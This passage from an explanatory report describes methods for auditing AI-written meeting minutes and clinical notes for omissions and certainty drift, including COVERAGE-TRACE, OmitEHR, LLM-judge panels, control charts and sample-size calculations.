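A small Δ suggests that the summary leaves out the fact. The full method averages Δ over up to three replacements, so that one odd replacement has less effect.

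The researchers tested COVERAGE-TRACE on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries, one with the chosen fact and one without. The facts included 24 reasons for decisions, 24 qualifications and 20 quantities. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the probability that the method scores a random summary missing the fact as more suspicious than a random summary that includes it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. COVERAGE-TRACE scored 0.764 to 0.825 with four small open models, compared with 0.640 for the best existing method they tried.

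Scores for a simpler version of the method, with one replacement, fell to between 0.533 and 0.553 when the researchers gave each summary a replacement meant for a different one. The method therefore responds to the chosen fact, but it also responds to wording. Accuracy fell to 0.591–0.624 after the researchers adjusted for the effect of harmless paraphrases. In one example, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source reversed the ranking of the two summaries.

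This makes COVERAGE-TRACE more useful as an extra check than as the basis of an audit. Someone has to choose the fact to check first, so the method can't detect an objection that nobody listed. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. The test used source passages of at most 3,500 characters, or roughly four minutes of speech. An integrity check found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, although excluding those pairs hardly changed the results.

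Using one of the models and a single replacement, the method had an accuracy of 0.888 for quantities but 0.719 for reasons behind decisions. If the same pattern holds for minutes, the method would detect a missing £2 million figure more reliably than a missing explanation of why the committee accepted the risk.

### OmitEHR

Reviewers have to decide which facts matter before they can look for missing ones. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues presented OmitEHR, which learns this from summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were in wide use. They used 5,000 hospital admissions, 3,500 of them for training. GPT-5-mini labelled 2.9 million sentences from the patients' notes by whether the clinician's summary reflected them. A smaller model learned from these labels to predict what a clinician would include.

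For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100. An LLM checks whether the AI summary covers each of them, and any sentence the summary doesn't cover becomes a candidate omission. Screening one summary took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13. The labelling was done once and cost about $678.

The researchers compared OmitEHR with a pipeline in which an LLM also judged importance. For 25 AI-written summaries, two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates from each system without knowing which system had produced them.

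| Result | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 | 83 |
| Confirmed by both | 71 | 17 |
| Average per summary, confirmed by at least one | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Average per summary, confirmed by both | 2.8 | 0.7 |

OmitEHR did better by either standard, but the number of apparent omissions depends heavily on which standard is used. The clinicians disagreed about 70 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates. Both rejected another 109, or more than four per summary, usually because they thought the information was unimportant.

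The test doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed. Finding out would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. The test also included no decoys, such as facts the summary already covered, so the researchers couldn't measure how readily the clinicians accepted a suggested omission.

A council with years of recorded meetings and human-written minutes could train a similar system. But the system would also learn to treat what the council's clerks left out as unimportant. If they rarely recorded objections, it would rank Reid's objection low and never check whether the minute included it. The council should add written rules, such as one that counts every condition and formal objection as important, even if the old minutes omitted them.

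### Auditing a whole archive

To detect drift, an organisation has to check many records the same way and track which direction the errors go. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give a useful example of the checking in *One note in three*, although they audited 565 newly generated notes rather than an archive. An LLM searched every note twelve times, eleven of them for one type of error, and proposed 13,678 errors. The researchers removed those it had rated unimportant and passed the remaining 5,898 to a panel of two models, with a third to settle disagreements. The panel confirmed 618. The model calls cost about $530, or less than a dollar a note.

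The number of confirmed errors depended heavily on the panel's instructions. The researchers had the same model review 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, under two standards. When they told it to reject any error it could reasonably dispute, it confirmed 9.3%. When they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79.0%. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

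A council that rewrote its judge's instructions between two audits could therefore conclude that its minutes had become much worse when they had not. It should keep the judge and its instructions the same from year to year. If the vendor withdraws the judge, the council should run the old and new judges on the same records before relying on the new one.

A computer should choose the records at random from a full list of approved ones, with some from every committee, because staff may pick the meetings they remember. The sample should include minutes from before the council used AI, where recordings survive, because otherwise nobody can tell whether AI drafts are more biased than the clerks' were. The auditor can also apply the speaker-by-speaker measure from the European Parliament study to this sample to check whose remarks are missing.

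**Swapped attributes.** A council can test its own tool with the method that changed only a person's gender in care notes. An auditor can change a speaker's name or job title in a transcript, have the tool summarise both versions and compare the results. She should run each version several times, since two summaries of an identical transcript can also differ. The test shows how the tool treats people now, but not which old records it affected.

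The council can script a test meeting with a hedged estimate, a lone objection and a conditional approval, so that it knows exactly what the minute should include. The script should also include a withdrawn proposal. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the three scribes recorded the splint as fitted. If staff read the script aloud, the test also covers speech recognition and speaker labels.

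An LLM can write the scripts, but its meetings tend to be too tidy, with perfect turn-taking and few loose ends. *OSynth* (2026) used one model to spot signs that a transcript was artificial and another to revise it. People who compared these transcripts with real ones identified the artificial one 56.3% of the time, compared with 79.6% for simpler AI transcripts and the 50% expected from guessing.

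Scripts may still be easier to write up accurately than real meetings. In the three-scribe audit, 18.3% of notes from scripts with deliberate traps had a confirmed error, compared with 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations with actors as patients. A good result on scripts is therefore weak evidence that the archive is accurate, but a decline from the previous month's result is a useful warning.

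The council should run the same scripts again after every model update, and also at regular intervals because it may not hear about an update. Fox and colleagues had no version identifier for any of the three scribes.

To compare two runs, the auditor can count only the facts whose result changed. Suppose that after an update the tool omits 12 facts it used to include and includes 3 it used to omit. If the update made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time. If the tool's output varies a lot from run to run, the auditor should run each version more than once before attributing the changes to the update.

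**Control charts.** Factories use control charts to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation. A council could plot, for each month, the share of changed sentences that became firmer. If there is no bias, the share should be near 50%, and with *n* changed sentences the usual limits are

0.5 ± 3√(0.25/*n*)

With 50 changed sentences a month, the limits are about 29% and 71%, and any month outside them is worth investigating. But a steady 60:40 tilt toward firmer sentences would exceed the upper limit only about once in twenty months, so the council also needs a running total of firmer sentences minus weaker ones. After a year and 600 changed sentences, that tilt would bring the total to about 120, while chance alone would typically leave it about 24 above or below zero.

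The centre line should stay at 50%. If the council used its first-year average instead, the chart could detect a new bias after an update but would miss one that had been there from the start, because the average would already include it.

### How many sentences to check

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a tool makes claims firmer more often than it makes them weaker. She can ignore the unchanged sentences and test whether the changed ones differ from an even split. If the true share that became firmer is *p*, the number of changed sentences she needs is about

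*n* = [1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no tilt, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the tilt if it exists. With *p* = 0.6, the auditor needs about 194 sentences whose certainty changed. If the tool changes the certainty of 40% of sentences, the auditor has to sample about 485 to find that many.

These values are plausible for single sentences. A 60:40 tilt is a ratio of 1.5, the low end of the range that Belem and colleagues found for most of their models. The models' average rates of change ranged from 30% to 49%. Rates were much lower for whole documents, so the table also includes a lower rate.

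| Firmer to weaker | Changed sentences needed | Sample if 40% change | Sample if 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 783 | 1,958 | 3,915 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 485 | 970 |
| 67:33 | 69 | 173 | 345 |

The auditor should sample only sentences that carry a claim, because a sentence like "The meeting opened at 7pm" expresses no degree of certainty that could change. She will also need more sentences than the table lists, since sentences from the same meeting tend to resemble each other. Suppose each set of minutes supplies ten sentences, four of them changed, and the correlation between changes in the same set is 0.1. She then needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many sentences, or about 630 from 63 sets of minutes.

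An imperfect judge increases the required sample size further. If the judge gets the direction wrong for 15% of the changed sentences, a true 60:40 tilt looks like 57:43, and the auditor would need about 400 changed sentences to detect it, twice as many as before.

An archive can also contain errors even when a check of a sample finds none. If 1% of records have an error, the chance of finding none in 300 independent checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So zero errors in 300 is still consistent with a rate near 1%, or about 100 faulty records in an archive of 10,000. This assumes that the check finds every error. If it catches only a quarter of them, the true rate could be near 4%.

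### What can distort an audit

An LLM judge may overlook the same things as the LLM that wrote the draft. If both treat a hesitant objection as unimportant, the draft omits it and the judge approves the omission. Sood and colleagues sensibly kept their judge separate from the models that wrote the minutes, but this may not be enough, since models from different developers are trained on much of the same text. DELEGATE-52 also showed that a judge can give high ratings to documents with serious errors.

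The best protection is to have people check a random sample of the records that the judge passed, as well as the ones it flagged. If they find serious omissions in 8 of 100 passed minutes, the council can estimate that about 8% of all passed minutes have them. Using two judges is of limited help, because they can disagree widely and the council must then decide which to believe. Under the same strict instructions, one of the judges in the three-scribe audit found errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes and the other in 54.8%.

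Human reviewers also disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in documentation were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Written rules reduce the disagreement but can't remove it, because an officer and an auditor need different things from the same minutes. An audit can at least report how many omissions each reviewer confirmed, as Lin and colleagues did, so readers can see how much the results depend on the reviewer.

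Staff time will usually cost more than the software. If someone needs two hours to check an hour-long meeting against its recording, 63 meetings take 126 hours. False alarms add to this time, and reviewers who see too many may stop reading the flags carefully. Checking also carries a privacy risk. The three-scribe audit sent every transcript and note to two model providers, so an organisation that did the same with real cases would need data-processing agreements with both. Fox and colleagues suggest replacing each name with the same substitute in the transcript and the note, because blanking names out would hide errors about who the patient is.

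Missing sources are harder to deal with. Suppose the council samples 40 sets of minutes, finds recordings for 30 and discovers serious omissions in three of those sets. The rate among those it could check is 10%. But if the other ten were all accurate, the rate in the whole sample would be 7.5%, and if they were all faulty, it would be 32.5%. The council can't assume that the missing recordings are typical, since it may have deleted those of its most sensitive meetings first.

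An auditor who works from unchecked transcripts should still listen to some of the audio, especially where speakers have accents that the speech recognition software handles poorly. Otherwise she will miss the transcription errors that the LLM copied into the record.

### Whether anyone runs such audits

Health services come closest to requiring comparisons of records with their sources. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure accuracy, including through "ongoing audits of clinical documentation". The second version of the guidance came out in March 2026, according to Ashfords' *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* (2026). Fox and colleagues add that organisations must also obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions.

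No hospital, council or company appears to have published results from a continuing audit that compares a random sample of its approved records with their sources and tracks the direction of the errors, though some may do this privately. Most published studies are one-off evaluations. For example, an evaluation of four AI scribes at an NHS trust in Oxford found that accuracy varied with the clinical workflow rather than the product.

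Fox and colleagues also found that regulators in Britain, Australia and the United States had set no standard for calculating an error rate. If two hospitals audited identical notes, one could therefore report that 28% contained an error and the other 97%, depending on how strictly each told the reviewer to judge.
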